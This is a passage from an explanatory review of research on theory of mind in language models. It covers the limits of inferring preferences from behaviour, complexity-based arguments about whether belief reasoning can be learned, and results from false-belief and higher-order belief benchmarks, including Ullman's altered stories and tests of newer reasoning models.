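| Liquorice | The liquorice is in the red box | Opens the box he thinks holds what he wants | Red | Blue |
| Chocolate | The liquorice is in the red box | Opens the box he thinks holds what he doesn't want | Red | Blue |

If Ben sees the boxes being filled, an observer can tell the first mind from the other two. No test of that kind can tell the second from the third, because a Ben who wants liquorice and chooses well behaves exactly like a Ben who wants chocolate and always chooses badly. A grin at the liquorice would help only an observer who already assumes that people grin when they get what they want.

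The third Ben is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how hard it is to exclude him without assuming something about people in advance. They split a person into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes, including mistakes due to false beliefs. Behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so that

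p(R) = π

Even if an observer already knows a person's whole policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, any reward function R is compatible with it. For every R, there is a planner (a way of turning a reward function into behaviour) that produces π. A trivial one ignores R and always outputs π. The person's behaviour therefore can't rule out anything they might want.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this doesn't help. Any pair (p, R) that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so it can't be much shorter than π itself. But three silly explanations need only π and a line or two of extra code:

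- the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way
- the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and chooses perfectly
- the person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and chooses as badly as possible

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. For instance, it would have to account for the finding that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer and give qualitative arguments for this. They prove, for any reasonable programming language, that reversing both the reward function and the planner, as in the third Ben, leaves the explanation's length almost unchanged.

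All the surviving explanations predict the same behaviour, so the ambiguity matters little for predicting Ben. But it matters a great deal for helping him, because a friend can't tell whether to hand the third Ben the chocolate or the liquorice. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function on which the helper falls short by at least half of the worst possible amount.

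People face the same ambiguity, yet they often agree about what somebody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about each other that they did not learn from observation. This gives some support to Lake and colleagues, though the inborn part might be quite small, such as a readiness to believe what other people say they want.

A language model can acquire those assumptions from what people write about each other's wishes. Such statements are themselves behaviour, and in principle every writer could have lied. But a model trained to continue human text learns to attribute wishes as people do, whether or not those attributions are true, and people also write the answers to theory-of-mind tests. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the model's developers have made an assumption about people by training it to reproduce human explanations.

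The model will then share people's blind spots. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a survey in which people's accounts of their own values depended on the order of the questions. Their theorem establishes that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, but it gives no reason to think that a machine must be worse placed than a person with the same explanations.

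### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues claim to have proved mathematically that nobody can build a human-like machine by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. Their claim is about computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. For intractable problems, the growth may be more like 2ⁿ, which is about a thousand steps at n = 10 and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe at n = 300.

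In van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia has perfect data and any learning method that anyone could ever invent. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each of them a situation s paired with something a person might do in it. She has to find an algorithm A, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour A(s) is among the human-like responses Bₛ slightly more often than a random choice from all possible behaviours B would be:

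Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

If 10 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, a random choice is right 10% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's system might only need to be right 11% of the time. The margin over chance, ε(n), can shrink as situations get more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She is also allowed to fail on most attempts.

The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether a short program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, given a guarantee that one of the two is true.

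Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. She could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat chance, a good predictor would have to exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. She would therefore have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Nearly all computer scientists believe that problems of this class have no fast solution, and if they are right, she cannot have such a method.

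The problem is in the step where she gives her method the strings. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, published the same year, Guerzhoy objects that a method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, while the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on those strings, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof does rule out a method that learns from every such distribution, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned from examples.

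Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to another task. Nothing in the proof depends on the behaviour being human, so it would also imply that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones, which is a trivial task.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound, since real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia and so face a harder problem. But they also made her problem harder in one respect, by requiring her method to cope with arbitrary data. Human behaviour is highly structured; for example, chess players mostly make legal moves, and people mostly produce grammatical sentences. The standard examples of unlearnable data are things like the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. A person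 with a pencil and a secret key could produce such data too, but we wouldn't consider someone socially inept for failing to predict it.

The result also fits badly with what language models do. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing systems "necessarily fail" to meet even Dr Ingenia's low standard. But if the situation is a page of text and the behaviour is the next word a person wrote, language models do far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem is about what happens as situations become ever more complex, and that a page of text is a small part of human life. They explain impressive systems by saying that anyone who finds one very human-like cannot be "testing it critically enough". That is often good advice to experimenters, but as an explanation it makes the theory hard to refute.

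Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of how human behaviour is distributed. It would also need to address inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images learned ImageNet partly because their structure suited photographs. Nobody has shown that a suitable bias for human behaviour is impossible, and language models are some evidence that a fairly good one may already exist. For now, the proof establishes nothing specific about people. Van Rooij and Guest still hold that research based on AI models can never adequately replace understanding human thought, according to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, which announced a further paper by them in 2026.

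### Is reasoning about beliefs itself too hard?

Other hardness results are about theory of mind directly, and about the difficulty of using it rather than learning it. They rely on dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for working out what people know after a series of events. The logic represents a situation as a set of possible worlds and links the worlds that a given person can't tell apart. A person knows something if it is true in every world they can't tell apart from the actual one.

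Bolander and Lequen (2022), in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, illustrate it with two generals who must attack a fort together and can communicate only by a messenger, who may be captured on the way. The first general decides to attack at dawn and sends word. If the message arrives, there are three worlds to consider:

1. The attack is on, and the message arrived. This is the actual world.
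2. The attack is on, but the messenger was captured.
3. The attack is not on, and no message arrived.

The first general can't tell whether his message arrived or was lost, and if it was lost, the second general can't tell that it was ever sent. So when the message does arrive, the second general knows about the attack, but the first doesn't know that he knows. A reply would fix that, but the second general wouldn't know whether the reply had arrived. Each successful message adds one layer of "knows that", but no number of messages makes the attack common knowledge.

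*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) proves that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a statement about somebody's beliefs is true after a given series of events. This makes the problem at least as hard as those that computer scientists ordinarily call intractable. Roughly, this is because an event that could have happened in e different ways can multiply the number of possible worlds by e, so u such events can multiply it by eᵘ.

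Van de Pol and colleagues found that the problem is already intractable with one person and one layer of belief. Psychologists had suspected that the difficulty came from the number of layers, since people do noticeably worse at around the fourth. The problem becomes tractable when the number of events and the number of ways each could have happened are both small. Of the 128 combinations of restrictions that researchers had considered, 14 remained open until Bolander and Lequen settled them. Only two of those 14 turned out to be tractable.

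These are all worst-case results. They show that no method is fast on every possible input, but they don't show how hard typical inputs are. With two worlds at the start and two possible outcomes for each message, twenty messages could produce about two million worlds, whereas in the generals' story they produce 22. A surprise party involves more people than the generals' story, but most of what happens is not in doubt, and a friend can ignore nearly everything the guests believe about anything other than the party.

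There is also no sign that people solve the hard version. Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, notes that epistemic logic usually assumes unlimited rationality, while both children and adults struggle to apply second-order reasoning in games. Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that the unrestricted problem is too hard to be a plausible account of human thinking. People must be solving an easier version, or using shortcuts that sometimes fail, and a machine would only have to do as well. The results are more useful to test designers, since a story with many uncertain events may be harder to follow than one with an extra "thinks that".

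### Understanding people by dealing with them

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher disputes an assumption behind all of these arguments, that we understand other people by drawing inferences from evidence. His 2001 interaction theory holds that people rarely infer hidden mental states. On this view, we see a man's anger directly in his scowl and posture instead of deducing it, and we can often see a person's intention in the way they move.

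On this view, social understanding is mainly a skill of responding to others, and it develops through practice. Babies exchange looks, sounds and gestures with their carers long before they can reason about beliefs. During their first year they also begin to share attention to objects and to learn what people do with them. The exchange itself helps them learn, because a partner who has been misunderstood will usually react. Somebody who only watched other people's exchanges would get no practice and no reactions to their own mistakes, however many they watched.

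A language model after its first stage of training is such a spectator. It has processed an enormous number of exchanges without taking part in any. Interaction theory should therefore predict poor performance at whatever depends on dealing with a partner, such as timing a reply, noticing that someone is lost, or changing course halfway through an explanation. It should predict better performance on stories, because text contains many of them. Interaction theorists think that narratives such as nursery rhymes, plays and films play an important role in teaching people the reasons others have for acting.

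Training on feedback adds only a little participation. Often a rater compares two finished replies to somebody else's question, which is closer to marking an essay than to having a conversation. Ratings from users are better because they come from the person the model did or didn't understand, but developers typically use them after the conversation is over. If the theory is right, feedback should improve a model's manner in conversation more than its grasp of what characters in a story believe.

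Interaction theory is least useful for explaining how people understand third-party beliefs. If Leo thinks that Dana knows about her party, a friend can't see this in the way he moves and has to hear about it or work it out. Dana may not even be in the room. The delay among deaf children of hearing parents is also a problem for the theory, since these children can see faces, share attention and play with their families from birth. If they lack talk about what people think, their case doesn't show whether they needed to take part in it or only to overhear it.

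A language model comes closer to separating exposure to conversation from taking part in it, because before feedback training it has learned from other people's conversations without ever joining one. If such a model could follow other people's beliefs in new stories, then taking part would not be necessary for that ability. Its success would be very little evidence that it could take part competently in a spoken conversation.

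## Written tests of false belief

Most tests of whether language models can follow other people's beliefs have used short written stories, because psychologists already had forty years' worth of false-belief stories when models became good enough to read them. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, argued that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in models trained only to predict text. The dispute that followed is largely about how much anyone can conclude from a right answer.

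Kosinski used two kinds of story. One followed the plot of Maxi's chocolate. In the other, a container's contents don't match its label, and the question is what a character who has seen only the label thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann report that Kosinski used new stories, written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis, because a model might have memorised the published ones. Each model received a story and the beginning of a sentence about the character, and Kosinski recorded the probability it gave each possible next word. He concluded that the best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, performed about as well as nine-year-old children.

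### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied within weeks. He took two of Kosinski's stories and changed small details that ought to change the answer. One story, retold here in both forms, is about a bag of popcorn:

- **Original:** The bag's label says "chocolate". Sam comes across the bag for the first time, can't see into it, and reads the label. What does she believe is inside?
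- **Altered:** The same, except that the bag is made of clear plastic, so its contents are visible.

In the original test, a container of popcorn is labelled "chocolate" and Sam can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Sam believes it contains chocolate, which is correct. In the altered version, the container is clear plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95%. A model can solve the original without considering Sam at all, by answering with whatever the label says, but that rule gives the wrong answer when the container is clear.

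Other changes to the story also removed Sam's reason to believe the label. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she believed had already told her about the popcorn, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. Ullman then had both of them come home and asked where Mark, who had moved the cat himself, would think it was. The model assigned a 99% probability to the basket. This is probably the most damaging of the eight alterations, because Mark's belief doesn't depend on what he can see or whom he trusts. The rule that people in such stories look in the old place gives the wrong answer for Mark.

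The results were also sensitive to details that should not matter. With the clear bag, GPT-3.5 correctly answered a less direct question, about which food Sam was delighted to have found. Ullman had first reported that it got this question wrong too, and traced the difference to an extra space in his prompt.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% success, because it has evidently not learned the method. That seems right for judging whether a model has a general method, but the average over ordinary cases still matters for estimating how often it will misjudge people in ordinary use.

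The right answer to some of the altered stories is debatable. In one, the cat's containers are see-through, but the story still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, and it never says that he looks around. A reader could reasonably take the question to be about what John thinks as he comes through the door. When Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room, the errors persisted. But *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) found that models did significantly better on his alterations when the text spelled out inferences that people make without being told. So models made at least some of the errors because they failed to work out what the scene was like, which they have to do before they can work out what anyone in it believes.

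Kosinski objected that Ullman had drawn on only two of Kosinski's forty tasks, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). The journal version of Kosinski's paper, published in 2024, made the test much harder to pass. Each task now had eight versions: a false-belief story, three close variants in which the character's belief is correct, and all four again with the objects swapped. A model had to get all eight right to get credit for the task, which random guessing would achieve less than once in 250 attempts. On this scoring GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, so Ullman had been largely right about that model. GPT-4, the best of the 11 models Kosinski compared, solved 75%, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes as comparable to six-year-olds.

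### Larger sets of tests in 2024

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, asked whether language models resemble Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioners' unconscious cues. They tested models up to GPT-4 on six sets of questions about social situations, including new ones built on Ullman's alterations. The models showed some ability on most sets but did much worse on items designed to defeat shortcuts, and no model was reliable across all six. Their warning against drawing conclusions from a few striking examples applied to both sides of the argument at the time.

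Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) made the most careful comparison with people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA2-70B and 1,907 people on false belief, irony, hints, faux pas, and stories involving lies and misdirection. Both people and models scored close to 100% on false belief, so the test could not distinguish them. According to the summary of the results in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony, while the other two models were worse.

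Raw scores on the faux pas test were misleading, because GPT-4 scored lower than LLaMA2 but understood the stories better. In one story, a woman has just moved into a new flat, and her visitor calls the curtains horrible, not knowing that the woman has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew, GPT-4 often replied that it couldn't tell from the story. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead which was more likely, it did very well, so its earlier answers apparently reflected caution rather than a failure to make the inference. LLaMA2 outscored people on the original test, but it still answered that speakers hadn't known when the stories no longer supported that conclusion.

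People do not always score near 100% on these tests either. On *ToMBench* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions covering eight kinds of task, GPT-4 scored more than ten percentage points below people overall but above them on false belief.

### Ten ways to change a story

Ullman deliberately did not provide a systematic set of alterations, since a published set would soon become training data. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) built such a set in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote seven base stories, altered each in up to ten ways, and generated 16 questions from every version, for 1,088 questions in all. The first five alterations below come from Ullman. Six models answered the questions twice, once directly and once after writing down, sentence by sentence, what the character believed.

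| Alteration | Shortcut that stops working | Correct, answering directly | Correct, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67% | 90% |
| The container is see-through | The character believes the label, or expects the object in its old place | 39% | 44% |
| The object is on the container, not in it | Anything moved in someone's absence stays hidden from them | 33% | 24% |
| The character can't understand the label | Looking at a label means learning what it says | 35% | 27% |
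| The character filled or labelled the container | The last thing someone reads settles what they believe | 46% | 50% |
| The question is about another person | Everyone in the story has the false belief | 72% | 77% |
| The object changes by itself, in a way the character knows about | Nobody knows about a change they didn't see | 56% | 44% |
| The story includes irrelevant details | The story's wording closely matches a familiar one | 67% | 79% |
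| The character can go by what usually happens | Beliefs come only from the latest label or sighting | 51% | 52% |
| A known trickster tells the character something false | People believe what they are told | 36% | 61% |
| The character has to infer the contents from other people's feelings | Some sentence states what the character will believe | 38% | 26% |

Irrelevant details made almost no difference when the models answered directly, so their direct answers didn't depend on closely matching the wording of a familiar story. With written reasoning, the same details lowered accuracy from 90% to 79%. The models did much worse when the alteration changed what the character could see or understand. Several of those scores are below 50%, which Nickel and colleagues treat as chance. This suggests that the models were usually giving the answer to the unaltered story.

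Written reasoning helped a lot with the trickster but made answers worse for four of the ten alterations. Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early fact, such as the character being unable to read, loses influence as the number of intermediate steps grows. The reasoning did seem to affect the answers, since correct steps went together with correct answers in all six models.

The last alteration in the table shows how demanding some of these stories are. Esther shakes a gift box and hears small things rattling that could be truffles or liquorice. A card from her parents says they are sure she will like it. She has told them that truffles are the only sweets she enjoys, so she should conclude that the box contains truffles, although it contains liquorice. Most people would probably get this right, but Nickel and colleagues did not test any people, and somebody might reasonably answer that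 Esther still doesn't know. The scores are also less precise than they look because, judging by the fractions, each model answered only about 8 to 14 questions per alteration.

The study appeared in February 2026 but tested models from 2023 and 2024 that have since been replaced: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Mixtral 8x7B, Yi 34B and DBRX. Llama 3 did best, scoring 100% on the unaltered stories and about 63% overall without written reasoning. Nickel and colleagues left out models trained to reason before answering because they couldn't control the format of that reasoning.

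### The same alterations on newer models

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested newer ones: GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini from xAI. They wrote new stories on Ullman's principles in case the models had read his paper. Sam's bag became a shoe box full of toys, and the character who couldn't read was now a driver at a road sign. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off.

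Most of the alterations now caused little trouble. Excluding two of the cat-type stories, Claude got full marks on every question with reasoning and averaged 0.7 out of 1 without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and then writes "nike shoes" on the label. Without reasoning, Claude wrongly answered that Jake believed the box held shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself, pointing out that he had just put the toys in. De Haan and colleagues conclude that models already had much of the necessary ability and that training them to reason has made them use it more reliably. This example fits that conclusion well, although asking "Why?" also gives the model a hint that something is wrong.

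Nearly every model failed the two remaining stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. The intended answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because he'll see the flower there. All the models chose the chest. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task", which looks like the pattern-matching that Ullman complained of.

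At least part of the problem is the story. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question. Adu only enters it, and readers then learn that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, so "on the chest" is a sensible answer to what he thinks at that point. De Haan and colleagues suggest that solving the story requires picturing the room, but they didn't check whether people who can picture it give the intended answer.

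A benchmark whose results they reproduce from earlier work gives better evidence of a remaining weakness. It mixes false-belief questions with true-belief questions, in which the character's belief is correct. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 100% of the false-belief questions right and 36% of the true-belief ones. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini scored 99.5% and 28.5%. A system that always answered with the object's old place would score 100% and 0%, so a near-perfect score on false-belief questions is weak evidence of understanding by itself. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, had the opposite problem, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones.

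### The curse of knowledge

People who get these stories wrong usually make the same mistake as GPT-4o. Three-year-olds say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is. Adults show a milder form of this bias, called the curse of knowledge, in which what they know interferes with their judgement of what others believe. In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, adults estimated how likely a character with a false belief was to search in each of several places. Those who knew where the object really was gave that place too high a probability. Later experiments with many more participants confirmed the effect but found that it was small, less than half the original size.

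A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines whether language models share this bias. Most evaluations only count correct answers, but a model could choose the correct location every time and still be biased towards the real one. According to the study, finding the bias in models would suggest a deeper similarity to the way people think.

The older results give some reason to doubt that the models' errors resemble people's. In Ullman's original popcorn story, GPT-3.5 gave the real contents a probability of 0% when asked what Sam believed. In the altered stories, the real contents were the right answer, but the model still attributed a false belief to Sam. o3-mini also attributed false beliefs to people who didn't have them. People who know the truth tend to make the opposite error and assume that others know it too. The models may make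 their error because most written stories about somebody moving a hidden object illustrate a false belief.

### Where the tests still find gaps

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark in *CogToM* to cover what the standard stories leave out. It has 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task. They tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-v3.2, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi K2. Each model had to answer directly and got each question five times, with the options reordered.

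Overall accuracy was about 45–55% for the Llama 2 models and over 80% for the best models. Average scores clustered between 90% and 100% on task types from earlier benchmarks, but the newer types were much harder. Models also scored lower on questions with extra layers of belief.

The weakest area was perception, which covers what someone else can see or otherwise sense from where they are. Median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while pairs of trained human annotators agreed on all the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on a task about whether a person knows about something they have or haven't seen. Children learn to do the second before the first. Tong and colleagues compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for small children are often hard for machines and vice versa.

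This fits the models' trouble with clear plastic and with objects in plain sight. It is less clearly a sign of a poor grasp of other minds. A question about what someone sees from the far side of a table requires spatial reasoning, which is hard from a written description and harder without intermediate steps. Text rarely spells out such details because readers can take them for granted. The models might do considerably better if they could reason first or look at a picture.

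The human figures measure how often two trained graduate students agreed, so they aren't ordinary test scores. The team then revised or dropped doubtful items. GPT-5.1 wrote many of the questions before taking the test, and the team checked more closely the questions where the annotators disagreed with its answers. It's hard to say which way this biases GPT-5.1's result.

Some tests use no stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 251 people and several models played games against a computer opponent. "Mentalization" is roughly another word for theory of mind. In one game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The program playing the employer adapted to the player, so a good player had to think about what the employer would expect.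 GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, but all three improved when told to predict the opponent's move before choosing, and GPT-4.1 then matched people.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. Sohail and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models respond to the usual names in habitual ways. GPT-5 adjusted better than people to the more sophisticated opponents. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, since people had three seconds per move, whereas the model could see the history of play and reason at length. But it's hard to attribute this success to a memorised story. Tests that require acting on what others know in less tidy situations have given more mixed results.

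### Does GPT-4o have a theory?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, think that counting right answers is the wrong approach. On their view, theory of mind is literally a theory, a causal model of how beliefs and wishes produce behaviour. Such a model should have three properties, and none of them requires it to resemble a person's:

- **Coherence:** it combines beliefs, wishes and costs in a systematic way.
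- **Abstractness:** it works the same way in situations that differ only on the surface.
- **Consistency:** predicting an action from a state of mind and inferring the state of mind from the action draw on the same model.

One test of coherence describes a character called Jason in a room with two closed containers, a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and likes. A sensible Jason crosses the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing but the fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o passed this test because its predictions matched a rule-based model of human reasoning better than they matched simplified versions that ignored beliefs, likes or distance.

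To test whether GPT-4o's reasoning was abstract, Muchovej and colleagues moved the problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each may be action, romance or both. The wait for a film replaces the distance to a container, and every case in one version has a counterpart in the other. If GPT-4o applied a single abstract model to both, its answers should match. Its predictions in the two versions correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4o also had to infer what the character believed or wanted from what he did. Its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well between versions, with a correlation of 0.78, but those about desires hardly matched, at 0.18.

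The two worlds are not quite equivalent, though. If the box contains both fruits, Jason can take the one he likes. If the first film is an action romance, someone who dislikes romance has to sit through the romance too, and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. This affects only 2 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and likes, but the farther container is the right choice in only 4 of the 27. Someone who waited in those two cases and otherwise made matching choices in both worlds would have a correlation of just under 0.8. The mismatch may therefore explain part of GPT-4o's low figure, but probably not all of it.

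The consistency test avoids this problem because it compares GPT-4o with itself inside a single world. Suppose GPT-4o infers from Jason opening the basket that he likes oranges. If it is then told that he likes oranges and holds the same beliefs as before, it should predict that he opens the basket. A model with a very odd theory of how people behave could still pass if it used the same theory to infer states of mind and to predict actions. GPT-4o fell short in both worlds, on a strict statistical measure and on a more lenient one that required only that it predict the action from the state of mind it had inferred.

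Unlike the failure Ullman found, in which a model answers an altered story wrongly, this one appears only when someone compares answers that might each look reasonable. It would matter to a person relying on a model for advice about a colleague, since the model might attribute the colleague's behaviour to a motive and then leave that motive out when predicting what he would do next.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with rules rather than with people's answers, so nobody knows how consistent people would be across all these cases. They tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and made it answer directly. They expected other models to behave similarly but accepted that later ones might not. Apparently nobody has published a test of a newer model against their standard. Reasoning improved performance on Ullman's alterations, which suggests that a current model would do better,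 though how much better is a guess.

### How much to read into a score

Training data can contaminate a test in several ways. Most simply, a model may have seen the question and its answer. Kosinski tried to prevent this by writing new stories, as did de Haan and colleagues, but a new story about toys in a shoe box still has the same plot as an old one about popcorn in a bag. Published alterations to the stories also become training material. Ullman, who published some, apologised in a footnote for probably making things harder for future researchers. A model that passes his altered tests in 2026 may have become better at understanding beliefs, or may have learned to expect tricks in test stories.

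Familiarity can also cause failures. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah, because they answer the question they expected. A model that treats the flower on the suitcase as the standard puzzle could be making a similar mistake, which would show that it reads carelessly in a familiar setting, not that it can't work out what people believe. Ullman's multiplication example doesn't quite fit such cases, because someone who can't multiply 213 by 261 still can't when told to look again, whereas Claude corrected its mistake about Jake.

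Models can also fail false-belief tests because they lose track of events. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), leading models often pass short false-belief stories but still score below people on harder tests. Scores rose substantially when a separate formal system parsed the story and recorded what happened. The models had apparently lost track of the plot at least as often as they had misjudged what someone would conclude from it. This is still a weakness in practice, because a person who misremembers who was in the room will also misjudge who knows what, but a better way of recording events could fix it.

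The evidence that a model can track beliefs is therefore strongest when it passes both the false-belief and true-belief versions of a new story, and the evidence that it falls short of people is strongest when it fails an item that people reliably get right. Few of the 2026 studies show that people reliably get their items right. Nickel and colleagues, de Haan and colleagues, and Muchovej and colleagues did not collect human answers to their new items, although doing so would be cheap.

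People could still disagree about what a perfect score shows. Ullman argues that a test can be valid for children but poor evidence about a machine, because people judge minds partly by what they know of the process behind the behaviour. A child who passes has read almost nothing and has had little chance to memorise tests of this kind. Studying that process directly may partly resolve the disagreement. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that the models they studied relied largely on a general mechanism for detecting when a representation no longer matches the world, whether that representation is a person's belief or an out-of-date photograph.

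## Tests of beliefs about other people's beliefs

Most false-belief stories test whether the reader can work out what one character thinks about a box or a bag. At the surprise party, the trouble comes from a second layer of belief, what Leo thinks Dana thinks. Psychologists have written questions with as many as nine layers. In 2024 a team based mainly at Google reported that GPT-4 could follow nested questions to about the same depth as adults can.

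*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), the final version of that work, used seven stories of about 200 words on subjects such as rivalry at work, an affair and a surprise. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters thought, felt or wanted, and ten about plain facts. Adults in the UK gave 29,259 answers. Each adult read one story and judged one statement, so nobody could improve with practice. The five models had to answer directly, and Street and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to "true" and "false".

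People got 90.4% of the statements about mental states right and GPT-4 got 88.6%, which is not a significant difference. Flan-PaLM, a Google model trained to follow instructions, got 84.3%. PaLM, the same model without that training, got 59.3%, and an older Google model answered "true" to every statement.

Street and colleagues based the human figure on the majority answer to each statement among the roughly 50 people who had judged it under the same conditions. A majority answer is usually right more often than individual respondents are, so a typical respondent probably scored below 90%, which makes GPT-4's result more impressive.

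In the best-known result, GPT-4 scored 92.9% on what the paper calls sixth-order statements, and people scored 82.1%. The abstract reports that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance, but the difference was not significant, and there were only 14 such statements, each tested in four conditions. At fifth order, people did significantly better than GPT-4.

### Counting events instead of verbs

A question can mention many layers of belief and still be easy. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, proposed a way to measure how much work the layers really require. Suppose that three things happen in an office:

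1. Ann puts a key in a drawer while Ben and Cal watch.
2. Cal leaves. Ann moves the key to a shelf while Ben watches.
3. Ben leaves. Ann moves the key to a box.

The question is where Ann thinks Ben thinks Cal thinks the key is. To find the effective order, one takes the question a layer at a time and looks for the latest event that settles each part:

| Part of the question | Event that settles it | Answer |
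|---|---|---|
| Where does Ann think the key is? | 3, the last move Ann saw | Box |
| Where does Ann think Ben thinks it is? | 2, the last move Ann knows Ben saw | Shelf |
| Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cal thinks it is? | 1, the last move all three saw together | Drawer |

Three different events settle the three parts, so the effective order is 3, and the answer is "drawer". In general, for a question with k layers, let sⱼ be the latest event that settles the first j layers. The effective order is the number of different events among them:

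r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}| ≤ k

If all three people stay in the room and watch every move together, the last move settles every part of the question, so r = 1 and the answer is "box". The question is worded the same, but a respondent can now answer it by saying where the key is, without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

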